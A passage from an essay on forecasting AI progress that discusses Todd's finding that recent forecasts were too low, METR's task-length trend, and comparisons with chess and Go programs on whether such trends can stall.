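In recent years, it would have been a mistake to discount every steep curve because of earlier false alarms. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too low. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public were furthest off, AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

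Eighteen months is a short period, and many of those forecasts concern the same boom, so their errors are not independent. Todd's results are good evidence of how people have been forecasting lately, but much weaker evidence of how often a promising new method takes over its field.

The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have correctly predicted growth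 but greatly underestimated its speed, though the change of tasks makes the comparison approximate.

Unlike the NeuroChess curve, METR's trend covers many models from competing laboratories, so it does not depend on one research group having enough time and computers. If one design stalls, another can continue the trend, as Monte Carlo tree search did in Go when the hand-built programs stopped improving. The forecast also extended less than two years ahead from about six years of data, whereas a forecaster in 1995 would have needed to predict 15 to 25 years ahead from almost no data. The models METR tests already do full-size tasks of the kind it measures, while NeuroChess played an opponent whose search was limited to two plies.

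A trend over many models can still stall. Go programs gained about a stone a year over three decades, but from 2000 they went about six years without a clear advance. Today's leading models are more alike than those Go programs were, since nearly all are large neural networks trained in similar ways. A problem with that approach could slow them all at once, and six years of data on them contain few independent tests of whether that will happen, however many models the data include.
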